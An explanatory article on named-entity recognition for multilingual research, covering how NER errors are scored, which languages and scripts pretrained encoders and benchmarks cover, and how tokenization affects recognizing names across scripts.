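# Language coverage and named-entity recognition errors in multilingual models used for research on diverse populations

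## Named-entity recognition and how its errors are counted

Named-entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the stretches of text, called spans, that name a person, place, organization or similar thing, and labelling each span with its type. The sentence "Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala met officials in Abuja on behalf of the WTO" contains three such spans: a person (Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala), a place (Abuja) and an organization (WTO).

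Researchers use NER to list the names in collections of text too large for anyone to read. Media scholars count the people who appear in the news, historians map the places mentioned in a collection of letters, and demographers link a person in one register to the same person in another. Interviewers also use NER to de-identify transcripts, which means removing names and other identifying details before sharing them. Among recent projects, *Custom Named Entity Recognition and Topic Classification for Global Health Publications* (2026) applies NER to scientific articles, and *Named Entity Recognition in Historical Italian* (2025) applies it to the *Zibaldone*, the very long notebook of the poet Giacomo Leopardi.

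Most current tools are built on a pretrained language model, a neural network that learns general patterns from a very large body of text before it is trained on labelled names. That text contains far more of some languages than of others, and far more of some people's names. In a study that covers several languages, or several communities writing in the same language, a tool may therefore recognise names more accurately for some groups than for others. The size of this difference depends partly on how errors are counted, and there is more than one accepted method.

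### From text to labelled spans

In a tagging model, a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, so a rare surname may become several tokens. The network then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context ("Washington" gets one vector after "Mr" and another after "in"). A classifier converts each vector into a score for every possible label. Finally, decoding joins the labelled tokens into spans.

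The labels follow a scheme called BIO, for begin, inside and outside. The first token of a name gets a B, any further token of the same name gets an I, and everything else gets an O. A suffix gives the type. With whole words as tokens, the correct labels for the example are these:

| Ngozi | Okonjo-Iweala | met | officials | in | Abuja | on | behalf | of | the | WTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
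| B-PER | I-PER | O | O | O | B-LOC | O | O | O | O | B-ORG |

Three types thus need seven labels. The separate B label is useful when two names of the same type are adjacent, because it marks where the second begins.

OpenAI (2026) describes Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal information in text. It recognizes eight kinds of span, including private persons, addresses and phone numbers. Its labels add an E for the last token of a span and an S for a span of one token, which makes four labels per kind plus the O, or 33 scores for every token. A decoder compares whole sequences of labels and picks the best one that obeys the rules of the scheme, rather than taking the best-scoring label for each token. Users can adjust the decoder to start and extend spans more readily, which catches more names but also produces more false alarms, or less readily, which has the opposite effect.

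Many models lack such a decoder and sometimes produce sequences that are invalid under BIO, such as an I-PER straight after an O, which continues a name that never began. One scoring convention turns the stray I into a B and counts a name, while another discards the fragment. *SeqScore* (Palen-Michel, Holley and Lignos, 2021) compares the two conventions on the same model outputs for MasakhaNER, a dataset covering ten African languages. The models were mBERT and XLM-R, two multilingual encoders (pretrained networks that supply the vectors). Discarding gave the higher score in every comparison, by 0.61 points out of 100 on average and by 1.27 points for mBERT on Kinyarwanda. This is because a wrong repaired span counts as a false alarm in addition to the missed name, while a discarded fragment leaves only the miss. Almost none of the papers that Palen-Michel and colleagues examined gave enough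 detail to show which convention they had followed, so small differences between published scores mean little.

### Kinds of tool

Researchers can choose among five broad kinds of tool.

- Library pipelines such as spaCy, Stanza and Flair are software packages that come with a ready-trained recognizer for each language they support. Kaushik and Anand (2026), in *AWED-FiNER*, describe their NER components as serving specific high-resource languages, meaning languages with plenty of digital text and labelled data.
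- Fine-tuned multilingual encoders start from a model such as mBERT or XLM-R. The researcher, or someone who has published the result, trains it further on sentences in which people have labelled the names.
- Zero-shot span detectors, of which GLiNER is the best known, need no labelled examples of the task. The user supplies the text and a list of types in plain words ("person", "clinic", "village"), and the model scores stretches of the text against each type.
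- Privacy filters look for whatever could identify someone, including phone and account numbers. Microsoft's Presidio combines hand-written patterns with spaCy's recognizer, whereas OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a single trained tagger.
- Prompted large language models receive an instruction to list or mark the names, and answer in generated text.

Unlike the output of the other tools, a generated answer must be matched back to the original text. Palen-Michel, Pickering and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenNER 1.0* that a language model may return names that never occurred in the sentence, or types that nobody asked for, and that the scorer must decide whether to drop or penalize these. For *REDACT*, a multilingual test of privacy tools, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) searched the source text for each string a model returned and left it unmatched if they could not find it.

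### Precision, recall and F1

Scoring starts from three counts. A true positive (TP) is a span that the system marks and that is correct. A false positive (FP) is a span that the system marks wrongly, and a false negative (FN) is a true span that it fails to mark. From these come precision, the share of marked spans that are correct, and recall, the share of true spans that the system finds:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

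F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is closer to the lower of the two, so a system with high precision and almost no recall gets a low F1. The calculation excludes tokens that are outside any name and that the system leaves unmarked, because most words are not names and a program that marked nothing would otherwise look accurate.

Suppose a system reads the example sentence and labels "Okonjo-Iweala" as a person and "Abuja" as a place. Exact matching counts a span as correct only if its boundaries and type are both right. "Abuja" is therefore correct, but "Okonjo-Iweala" is wrong because the true span includes "Ngozi". The system also missed "WTO". That makes one true positive, one false positive and two false negatives, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.40. If any overlap of the right type counts as correct, "Okonjo-Iweala" is correct too, and the same output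 has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.80.

*ProgGen* (2024) follows an older convention that gives half credit to a span that overlaps the correct one without matching it exactly. Other evaluations score tokens instead of spans, so long names count more than short ones.

| Rule applied to the same output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span and type | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
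| Half credit for an overlap | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Words inside names, one by one | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Full credit for an overlap | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Exact matching remains the usual standard in NER research. Evaluations of privacy tools often use overlap instead, on the grounds that annotators disagree about a name's boundaries, such as whether to include a title, even when they agree that a name is there.

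The choice between exact and overlap matching can reverse a ranking of detectors, and so change which one a researcher picks. Vats and colleagues ran five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. When they counted overlaps, OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached an F1 of 0.512 and GLiNER 0.320. Under exact matching, GLiNER fell only to 0.293, while the Privacy Filter fell to 0.171. Part of that larger fall may come from the Privacy Filter's eight broad categories, which fit badly onto the benchmark's 51 narrow ones. Both scores are worth checking. *Named Entity Recognition in Historical Italian* treats a wide gap between them for an entity type as a sign that the system gets that type's boundaries wrong.

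### Averages over unequal groups

Most published scores pool many types of entity, and sometimes many languages. A micro-average adds up all the true positives, false positives and false negatives and computes one score from the totals. Every name has equal weight, so the largest class affects the score most. A macro-average is the plain mean of the scores for each class.

Micro-averaged recall can look good even when a tool misses many names in the language with fewer names. In a hypothetical set of interviews with 900 names in one language and 100 in another, a tool might find 95% of the first group and 50% of the second. Its micro-averaged recall would be (855 + 50)/1,000, or 0.905, while its macro-averaged recall would be (0.95 + 0.50)/2, or 0.725. If the tool missed every name in the smaller group, its micro-averaged recall would still be 0.855.

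Something close to this happens with real tools when the classes are types of information. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, had annotators mark 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They separated direct identifiers, such as a full name or case number, from details like dates and places that identify a person only in combination. On the test documents Presidio had a recall of 0.707 over everything. For direct identifiers alone, with each counted as found only if the tool masked all its mentions, the figure was 0.460. Direct identifiers made up just 4.4% of the annotated mentions, so they barely moved the overall number, although they are the ones that give a person away. (Presidio had missed all the case numbers, a category it had no training for.)

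Macro-averaging keeps large classes from hiding poor results on small ones, but only among the classes being averaged. Vats and colleagues report a score of 0.512 for the Privacy Filter, which drops to 0.254 when each of the 51 types counts equally, but both figures pool all 25 languages. OpenNER averages over datasets instead, so Luo, with 185 test sentences, has as much weight as Hindi, with 21,657. Even so, mBERT has a respectable mean F1 of 74.42 across the collection, although it fails completely on Amharic because its pretraining left out the script. Researchers with Amharic interviews would see this problem only if scores were reported separately for each language.

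Separate figures are harder to get for groups of people than for languages. Recall is easy to calculate for each group because every true name in the labelled data belongs to a known group, so audits that compare groups' names mostly report recall. Precision cannot be split in the same way, because when a tool marks a word such as "officials" as a name, the error involves no true name and cannot be assigned to a group.

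### Which errors matter for what

F1 also combines different kinds of errors. A system can miss a name, mark one where there is none, or find a name but get its boundaries, its type, or both wrong.

In *Doing Named Entity Recognition?*, Manning (2006) counted these errors in his own English recognizer's output on a standard set of news text and found 118 missed names, 120 false alarms, 472 wrong types, 102 wrong boundaries, and 75 spans with both the wrong type and wrong boundaries. The system had detected the name in nearly three quarters of these errors. Yet exact-match F1 penalizes such errors most, because a name with a wrong boundary counts as both a false positive and a false negative, whereas a missed name counts only as a false negative. Manning objected that tuning a system for F1 trains it to leave a name unmarked whenever it is unsure. If the names a model is unsure about come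 mostly from one language or community, that community's names go missing from the data.

Ortmann (2022), in *Fine-Grained Error Analysis and Fair Evaluation of Labeled Spans*, proposed a scoring method that counts each such case once. On German text, it raised the F1 of Stanza's recognizer from 85.05 to 88.80, and on the Okonjo-Iweala sentence it gives 0.50 instead of 0.40. This method better describes how well a system annotates, but it still weights all errors equally, and how much an error matters depends on what the researcher does next.

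| Error | Example | Effect on a count of names | Effect on de-identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed span | "WTO" left unmarked | Too low | The name stays readable |
| Wrong boundary | "Okonjo-Iweala" without "Ngozi" | Total correct, but the full name is lost | Part of the name stays readable |
| Wrong type | "Abuja" marked as a person | One type too high, another too low | None, if the tool masks every type |
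| False alarm | "officials" marked as an organization | Too high | The text loses a harmless word |

The accuracy of an entity count depends on the balance between misses and false alarms. If TP is the number of true positives, P is precision and R is recall, the tool marks TP/P spans and the text contains TP/R, so the ratio of the tool's count to the true count is R/P. The total is right whenever precision and recall are equal, even if both are poor. F1 does not show whether a tool overcounts or undercounts. A tool with precision 0.9 and recall 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72 and undercounts by a third, while a tool with precision 0.6 and recall 0.9 has the same F1 and overcounts by half.

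A language model can mark too many names in one language and too few in another. *Universal NER v2* (Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) gave three models the same guidelines that human annotators had followed. In a set of English sentences, people marked 682 names and GPT-5 mini marked 1,262, apparently because it included generic references to organizations. In Hebrew and Korean, all three models marked 30 to 60% fewer names than people did. A comparison of raw counts across those languages would show a large difference, much of it caused by the tool.

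Wrong types distort a count less noticeably, by moving names from one category to another. Some of these types are not clearly wrong. The White House is an organization when it announces a policy and a place when people meet there, and human annotators often disagree about such cases. On the Korean test sentences, agreement between annotators was 0.945 for persons and only 0.443 for organizations. A count of people is therefore more reliable than a count of institutions, whichever tool produces it.

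Boundary errors barely affect a simple count of mentions, but they can ruin record linkage. If a program extracts "Okonjo-Iweala" from one document and "Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala" from another, it may list two people, and a study that infers gender from given names can't use the shortened form. *Extensive Error Analysis and a Learning-Based Evaluation of Medical Entity Recognition Systems* (2020) makes the same point about clinical terms, where some spans with imperfect boundaries are fully acceptable and others are useless, depending on the task.

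Recall matters most in de-identification, so some evaluators replace F1 with F2, which gives recall double weight. Pilán and colleagues count a person's name as protected only if the tool has completely masked every mention of it, since one unmasked mention is enough to reveal the name. This is a much stricter test than ordinary recall. If a tool had a 90% chance of catching each mention, and its errors were independent, it would fully hide a name that occurs four times in only 66% of cases (0.9 to the fourth power). Real errors are not independent, since a model that misses an unfamiliar name once is likely to miss it again, so the true figure probably lies between 66% and 90%, with the failures concentrated on particular people. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of anonymization tools, reports that a tool may remove some mentions of a name and leave others, even where names appear in plain form.

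False alarms are also a problem here, though not for the participant. Pilán and colleagues also tried a general-purpose NER model that masked everything it could recognize, from people and dates to laws and works of art. It caught 94% of the direct identifiers, but more than half of what it masked did not need masking. Removing most of the places, dates and institutions from an interview protects the speaker but may make the interview useless to the researcher.

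## Which languages and scripts pretrained models cover

People speak roughly 7,000 languages. The two multilingual encoders already mentioned, mBERT and XLM-R, learned from text in about 100 of them. Developers usually call these the languages a model "supports", and software libraries use the same word, but it can mean at least four things:

- The model's pretraining text includes the language.
- The tokenizer's vocabulary includes the script, so the model can represent the words at all.
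- Labelled NER data exist in the language, so someone can train a model to find names in it.
- Somebody has tested how accurately a tool finds names in the language.

A language can meet one of these conditions and fail the others.

### Spanish, Amharic and Ghomálá'

Spanish meets all four conditions. Amharic, the most widely used language of government in Ethiopia, meets some of them, depending on the model. Neither encoder was pretrained on Ghomálá', a language of western Cameroon. The figures below come from the tables Palen-Michel and colleagues compiled for OpenNER.

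| | Spanish | Amharic | Ghomálá' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 500 million | 35 million | 0.4 million |
| Wikipedia articles | 1,983,918 | 15,370 | 0 |
| In the pretraining text of | mBERT and XLM-R | XLM-R | neither |
| Script | Latin | Ge'ez | Latin |
| Script in the vocabulary of | mBERT and XLM-R | XLM-R | mBERT and XLM-R |
| Hand-labelled sentences in OpenNER | 29,104 | 2,500 | 4,833 |
| Corpora with test results in OpenNER | 2 | 1 | 1 |

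The difference in pretraining comes from how developers chose their text. mBERT learned from the 104 languages with the largest Wikipedias, according to its Hugging Face documentation page, *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*. A Wikipedia's size depends on how many people write for it, which is only loosely related to how many people speak the language. Basque has fewer than a million speakers and 445,654 articles, about 29 times as many as Amharic. Ghomálá' has no Wikipedia, so this rule could not have included it. XLM-R's developers used web pages instead, and their list includes Hausa, which mBERT lacks, but leaves out Yoruba, which mBERT has. Hausa and Yoruba each have more than 40 million speakers.

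Whether a model's vocabulary includes a language's script matters more for NER than whether its pretraining text includes the language. mBERT's vocabulary has no Ge'ez characters, so its tokenizer replaces every Amharic word with the same "unknown" token. The classifier then cannot distinguish a name from a verb, however much labelled Amharic it is trained on, which is why mBERT fails completely on Amharic in OpenNER. mBERT was not pretrained on Ghomálá' either, but it reaches an F1 of about 70 on that language after fine-tuning on 3,384 labelled sentences. Ghomálá' uses Latin letters, so the encoder could represent the words and learn from the examples. This comparison covers only two languages, but the same mechanism applies to any script missing from a model's vocabulary.

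The amount of labelled data in a language depends on who organized an annotation project. Ghomálá' has about one ninetieth as many speakers as Amharic but nearly twice as many hand-labelled sentences, because the second round of MasakhaNER included it. The MasakhaNER texts are local news, so the test results for both languages may not hold for interviews or letters.

### How many languages the encoders cover

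The number of languages covered has not grown steadily from one generation of encoders to the next. Most of the counts below come from *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the broadest of these models. The count for Glot500-m comes from *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026), an index of the resources available for each language. The two papers' counts for XLM-R differ by one language.

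| Encoder | Year of paper | Languages in pretraining | Share of about 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 2019 | 104 | 1.5% |
| XLM-R | 2020 | 99 or 100 | 1.4% |
| Glot500-m | 2023 | 534 | 7.6% |
| mGTE | 2024 | 74 | 1.1% |
| EuroBERT | 2025 | 15 | 0.2% |
| mmBERT | 2025 | 1,833 | 26% |
| MrBERT | 2026 | 35 | 0.5% |
| ModernELECTRA (multilingual version) | 2026 | 46 | 0.7% |

Several recent encoders cover fewer languages than mBERT because their developers concentrated on quality in a smaller set. *MrBERT* (Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues, 2026), for example, focuses mainly on Spanish, Catalan, and biomedical and legal text. Such models work less well in languages outside their pretraining set. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) uses XTREME, a standard set of multilingual tests, to evaluate a compact model pretrained on 46 languages. Sixteen of the test languages were missing from its pretraining text,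 including Tamil, Burmese, Georgian, Persian, Yoruba and Quechua, and several of these use scripts that were also missing. On NER and part-of-speech tagging in these languages, the model fell far behind encoders pretrained on about 100 languages or more.

mmBERT has the longest list, but most of the languages on it had a very small share of the training. Marone and colleagues began with 60 languages, added 50 more with at least 200 million tokens of text each, and introduced the remaining 1,723 only in the last phase. That phase used about 100 billion of the 3 trillion training tokens, or roughly 3%. Even if all 1,833 languages had shared it equally, each would have had about 55 million tokens. In fact the phase also included English text and code. For the larger of the two published models, Marone and colleagues ran the last phase three times with different mixtures, only one of which contained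 all the languages, and then merged the resulting models.

mmBERT's developers report that adding languages late in training roughly doubled performance on low-resource languages, so a little text is much better than none. But on XTREME's NER test, which covers far fewer languages, mmBERT's F1 was 58.2, compared with 61.4 for the base version of XLM-R. Adding languages can also reduce accuracy on those a model already covers. Glot500, an extension of XLM-R, did best on many of the least-resourced languages in OpenNER but worse than XLM-R on Spanish and Swedish. Palen-Michel and colleagues suspect that the additional training overwrote some of what XLM-R had learned.

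An encoder's language list does not show which languages have ready-made recognizers, because those also need labelled data. Libraries such as spaCy and Stanza can split text into words in more languages than they can find names in, so a language on a library's general list may have no NER component. NameTag 3, a 2025 tool that Kaushik and Anand mention, finds names in Arabic, Chinese and 15 European languages, but not in Hindi or Swahili.

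### The coverage of the world's languages

In 2020 Pratik Joshi and colleagues proposed the most widely used scale of language resources. They sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled text each had. The lowest, class 0, is called the Left-Behinds, and class 1 the Scraping-Bys. The highest, class 5, is called the Winners and contains English, Spanish, French, German, Japanese, Arabic and Mandarin.

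The classes are more precise than the label "low-resource", which Massoud and Ahmadi found applied in the titles and abstracts of research papers to 1,073 languages with anywhere from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. Because each class still groups very different languages together, their ABAQUS index gives each of 8,168 languages a score from 0 to 100. The list is longer than the usual 7,000 because it comes from Glottolog, a catalogue that includes languages no longer in use. The score combines a language's presence in nine large text collections, eleven multilingual models and nine benchmarks with the number of published grammars and dictionaries and the amount of translated text.

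By this measure, 6,012 languages (73.6%) score below 10, and more than half of those score 0. Only 2.4% score above 50. For the 1,882 languages that also appear in Joshi and colleagues' scale, the median score rises from 7.7 in class 0 to about 95 in class 5, so the two measures largely agree.

ABAQUS has two limits for a researcher who wants to find names. Massoud and Ahmadi matched languages by their standard codes after removing any mention of the script, so a language counts as covered even if a model learned it in a different script from the researcher's texts. They also checked the index against five tasks, none of which was NER. The closest was part-of-speech tagging, which labels every word as a noun, verb and so on. For that task, the weights that best predicted performance were 6.0 out of 10 for translated text, 2.8 for grammars and 1.3 for inclusion in models. The low weight for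 inclusion may only mean that it overlaps with the other measures, but it is still a reason not to predict a model's accuracy from its language list. Massoud and Ahmadi describe their count of models as a measure of claimed coverage, and they treat the claim as unverifiable for any language that no benchmark includes.

### What happens when a program misidentifies the language

Some tools use separate models for different languages, so the language of a text must be identified before NER begins. Kaushik and Anand's AWED-FiNER collection has 49 models for 36 languages. The user, or a language model acting for the user, chooses a language, and a server loads the matching model and returns its labels. If the choice is wrong, the wrong model labels the text without an error message.

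Programs that identify languages usually choose from a fixed list, so a text in an unlisted language still gets a listed label, often that of a related language or one with similar spelling. Related languages that share a script are also easy to confuse. Hindi and Bhojpuri, for example, are both written in Devanagari and share many words. AWED-FiNER has a model for each, and a Bhojpuri interview labeled as Hindi goes to the model trained on Hindi. In the web version, the two models also use different sets of entity types. A study comparing the two communities would then find differences in the kinds of names they mention that came partly from which model processed each text. Kaushik and Anand tested each model on sentences in its own language, so their scores don't include the effect of language identification errors.

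When people switch languages during an interview, the same problem arises within one document, because a single language label for the whole transcript sends some sentences to the wrong model. Many people in North Africa write Arabic in Latin letters, often mixed with French. A program that identifies languages by their script won't label these messages as Arabic, and a recognizer trained on Arabic-script news would perform poorly on them anyway. In OpenNER, mBERT outperformed XLM-R on a collection of these texts, 81 to 73, although XLM-R did better on average.

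A single multilingual encoder avoids the routing problem because it takes text in any language without a label, but its developers relied on language identification to sort web pages for pretraining. All 1,833 languages in mmBERT come from FineWeb2, a web collection sorted in this way. If the sorting program mistook one language for another, mmBERT's list includes a language whose training text was partly or mostly in another language. Massoud and Ahmadi cite audits that found low-quality text to be a particular problem in web collections for less-resourced languages, so raw counts overstate how much usable text these languages have.

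The same problem affects NER datasets built from web text. In *FINERWEB*, Golde, Haller and Akbik (2025) found that some pages in other languages contained English advertisements, which their software rated as useful because they contain many names. They added a second language-identification program to remove English passages. That program's name indicates that it distinguishes 51 languages, while the dataset covers 91, so it could detect English but not every confusion between two other languages.

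### How many languages anyone has tested

Tests are the only direct evidence that a tool works in a language. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) audits 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. A language model extracted each benchmark's details from its paper, and the researchers then checked them by hand.

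Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets. Many languages appear in only one, so their results cannot be checked against a second test. The paper's figures for how many are inconsistent. Its abstract gives the share as 36%, while the main text gives it as "48 of 219 languages (37%)". But 48 of 219 is 22%, and 36% of 219 would be 79 languages. The percentage may come from an earlier, smaller version of the data, since 48 is 37% of about 130 languages. The appendix does not settle whether the share is 22% or about 36%.

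The benchmarks cover 62 languages of sub-Saharan Africa, 45 of Europe and 43 of South Asia, but only 14 of the Americas, 9 of Central Asia and 2 of the more than 1,400 living languages of Oceania. Uppadhyay and colleagues describe both Oceania and South America as having very poor or no representation. Most of the languages use the Latin script. The Ge'ez, Khmer and Myanmar scripts, used in Ethiopia, Cambodia and Myanmar, each appear in only one to three benchmarks.

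A language can also be among the 219 without anyone having tested NER in it. At least seven of the 51 benchmarks include NER, and only Naamapadam, which covers languages of India, is devoted to it. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted the benchmark tasks into 15 categories. The Winners have tests in a median of 14 categories, while languages in classes 0 to 2 typically have tests in one to three. For the Left-Behinds, these are most often translation or sentiment classification. A model can classify a sentence's sentiment correctly without recognizing the names in it.

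More than half of the tests (56% of dataset-language pairs) consist of text translated from English. This matters particularly for names, because a translated news story about Ohio contains the names of American people and towns. A recognizer could do well on such text and still miss the names that people in the target country use.

Prompted language models are harder to assess, because their developers often publish no list of languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked the documentation of 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. Developers provided a breakdown of the languages in the training data for nine of the 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and for none of the eight closed models. Developers of about a third of the 23 models reported no multilingual test. The three tests that developers cited most often measure translation, general knowledge and mathematics.

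### What the NER datasets contain

General benchmarks include so little NER that the evidence for most languages comes from dedicated NER datasets. OpenNER, Universal NER and FiNERweb are three of the broadest recent ones.

| | OpenNER 1.0 | Universal NER v2 | FiNERweb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Languages | 52 | 22 | 91 |
| Source of the labels | People | People | Two language models |
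| Entity types | 60 | 3 | About 235,000 |
| Size | 832,064 sentences | 3 million tokens | About 226,000 passages |

OpenNER combines 36 existing corpora and keeps their original labels, so the annotation rules differ between languages and may partly explain differences in scores. The amount of data also varies greatly. Kazakh has 112,702 labelled sentences, 45 times as many as Amharic, although Amharic has about twice as many speakers. The regional balance reflects which projects published their data. The two MasakhaNER datasets supply 21 of the 52 languages.

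Universal NER is better suited to comparing languages, because its annotators all follow the same guidelines and mark only people, places and organizations. Blevins and colleagues added eleven datasets in the second version. Four of these, in Czech, Indonesian, Japanese and Korean, contain the same 1,000 sentences, which the collection also has in six other languages, so a researcher can test a tool on the same content in ten languages. These four sets are for testing only, so training a recognizer for Korean requires other data. The collection's 22 languages belong to six families: Indo-European, Afroasiatic, Austronesian, Sino-Tibetan, Koreanic and Japonic. This leaves out the Bantu languages and their relatives, the Dravidian languages of southern India, the Turkic languages, and every indigenous language of the Americas.

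FiNERweb covers more languages by using language models instead of human annotators. Golde and colleagues selected about 2,500 web passages per language and had GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B list the names in each passage with their types. They discarded names that did not match the passage text exactly or were listed out of order, which removed almost a quarter of Gemma's annotations. They then merged the two lists. Only 31.5% of the annotations matched exactly between the two models. Some of this disagreement may be over wording, since the models could use any names for the types, but the low agreement shows how much the labels depend on which model produces them.

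To check the labels, Golde and colleagues had a third language model, from the Qwen family, rate 25 examples per language. The labels averaged 3.99 out of 5 for correctness and 4.05 for completeness. Correctness was lowest for Amharic, Kurdish and Oriya. These ratings are uncertain, because a model that is weak in Amharic is also less reliable at rating Amharic labels. FiNERweb is useful for training recognizers, but a high score on it would partly measure agreement with GPT-4o mini and Gemma.

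Labels like these are called silver, as opposed to gold labels made by people, and papers do not always separate the two. Golde and colleagues list PAN-X, also known as WikiANN, among human-labelled resources covering over 150 languages. Palen-Michel and colleagues exclude it from OpenNER because its labels were created automatically. XTREME's NER test also comes from PAN-X, so the comparison between mmBERT and XLM-R above uses silver labels.

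### Regions, families and scripts still outside

Encoders and datasets tend to omit the same languages. To build FiNERweb, Golde and colleagues started from a web collection with more than 1,000 languages and kept only those in XLM-R's training data, assuming that newer language models would support the same ones. FiNERweb therefore lacks Kinyarwanda, which has 15 million speakers, and Igbo, which has 31 million. It also has no indigenous languages of the Americas or the Pacific islands, because XLM-R's list includes none.

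OpenNER has no such language either. Palen-Michel and colleagues describe its coverage as thin in Asia and South America beyond the majority languages of the larger countries, and as slight for indigenous and minority languages outside Africa. It has no text in the Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Khmer, Burmese or Georgian scripts. The broader audit has three languages from the family that includes Khmer and Vietnamese, three from the family that includes Thai and Lao, two from the Quechuan languages of the Andes, and none from the Oceanic languages, which include Fijian, Samoan and Māori.

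Some of the missing languages have NER data, but researchers could not use it. Palen-Michel and colleagues rejected a Burmese dataset because its labels contained 2,980 invalid sequences. They also rejected a Bangla dataset with 311 invalid sequences, and a collection in Hindi, Odia, Telugu and Urdu with 1,662 incomplete labels. A program can repair some of these errors, but others need someone who reads the language to decide where one name ends and the next begins.

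Smaller projects cover some languages that the three large collections do not. AWED-FiNER, for example, has recognizers for Bodo, Manipuri, Mizo, Santali and other Indian languages. Researchers may therefore find a recognizer for a language that appears on no general list, but they have to search for the language by name and check which script the training data used.

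## How scripts and tokenizers affect recognition

mBERT's failure on Amharic is an extreme case, because its tokenizer has no characters for the script at all. More often a tokenizer has the characters but cuts names into many small pieces, or the writing system lacks a signal that helps with English names, such as capital letters. Researchers disagree about how much of the accuracy gap between languages comes from these differences.

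### How a tokenizer cuts a name

UTF-8, the standard way to store text as bytes, uses one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic letter, and three for a Devanagari or Chinese character. Most language models read text through a subword vocabulary, a fixed list of frequent character sequences, which developers often build with byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts from single bytes or characters, adds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text to the list as a new token, and repeats until the list reaches a chosen size. If the sample is mostly English, the list will include whole English words, while a Burmese word may remain split into fragments.

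mBERT's vocabulary starts from characters, so it cannot represent a character that its sample lacked. Many newer models, including Qwen and OpenAI's GPT models, start from bytes. They can represent any character, but a rare one may take two or three tokens.

Google's ByT5 skips the merging and treats every byte as a token, so anyone can work out by hand how it cuts a name:

| | Latin | Devanagari |
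|---|---|---|
| Name | Gandhi | गांधी |
| Characters | 6 | 5 |
| Tokens (bytes, in hexadecimal) | 47 61 6E 64 68 69 | E0 A4 97, E0 A4 BE, E0 A4 82, E0 A4 A7, E0 A5 80 |
| Number of tokens | 6 | 15 |

The Devanagari form has one fewer character but 15 tokens, two and a half times as many. Every Devanagari character begins with the byte E0 followed by A4 or A5, so ten of the 15 tokens barely distinguish one letter from another.

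A subword tokenizer merges some of a text's bytes into longer tokens. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured how several models split the names of 601 people into tokens. Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open-weight language model, used 16.5 tokens per name in Devanagari and 5.7 in Latin letters. That is about one token per Devanagari character, so a name like गांधी would take around five. Llama and Gemma, two American models, used 10.1 and 9.3 tokens per name for the same Devanagari names.

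A tokenizer's fertility, the average number of tokens it produces per word, varies widely across languages. Teklehaymanot and Nejdl (2025), in *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias*, ran the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on translations of the same 1,012 sentences into about 200 languages. A sentence took 50 tokens on average in the Latin script, 334 in the Odia script and 357 in the Myanmar script. Each Odia character took about two and a half tokens. High fertility makes a model slower and more expensive to run, but the study did not test whether it makes the model less accurate.

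### How names get lost

Recognition suffers most when the tokenizer's vocabulary lacks characters that a language uses. Zheng (2026), in *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages*, reports an NER F1 of 0 for unmodified mBERT on both Sinhala and Amharic. Even in a script that mBERT covers, if one letter of a name is missing from the vocabulary, the tokenizer treats the whole word as unknown and the name is lost.

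Sindhi adds its own letters to the Arabic script, and *Enhancing NER Performance in Low-Resource Pakistani Languages using Cross-Lingual Data Augmentation* (2025) suggests that these letters may weaken results when one model learns several Pakistani languages together. *Generative vs. Encoder Models for Multilingual NER* (2026) reports that Marathi reached an F1 of about 0.75 on the Indian-language dataset Naamapadam, while Odia stayed below 0.20. Marathi shares its script with Hindi, while Odia has its own. But Odia also had very little training data, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the script.

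Splitting a name into more tokens creates more chances for error. If a model labeled each token correctly 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would label every token correctly in 89% of 6-token names but only 72% of 16-token names. Real errors are not independent, and many recognizers avoid most of this problem by labeling only the first token of each word, but they still have to recognize rare names from fragments.

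Capital letters help a model find names in English. They help less in German, which capitalizes every noun, and not at all in Arabic, Hindi, Chinese or Amharic, whose scripts have none. *Introducing various Semantic Models for Amharic* (2020) lists the lack of capitals as one of the main difficulties of Amharic NER, because it rules out the simplest patterns for picking out names. Transcripts of English interviews can lose the same signal if the transcription software leaves out capitals.

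Many languages attach grammatical endings or prefixes to names. "In Helsinki" is *Helsingissä* in Finnish, and "and to Baghdad" is a single written word in Arabic. Tokenizers choose their pieces by frequency, so they often split such words in the wrong place. The review *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes how common algorithms break up meaningful parts of words in languages with complex inflection. Affixes also affect scoring and record linkage. If annotators label whole words, the Arabic span for Baghdad includes "and to", and a program that compares exact strings will count it as a different place from Baghdad.

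The same name can have several spellings. Arabic and Hebrew writers usually leave out the marks for short vowels but sometimes include them. Many South Asians write their language in both its own script and Latin letters. Standard schemes for converting names into Latin letters can also give different results. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (Ebing, Keller and Glavaš, 2026) gives the example of Чайковский, which becomes "Chaĭkovskii" under one scheme and "Čajkovskij" under another. The usual English spelling is "Tchaikovsky."

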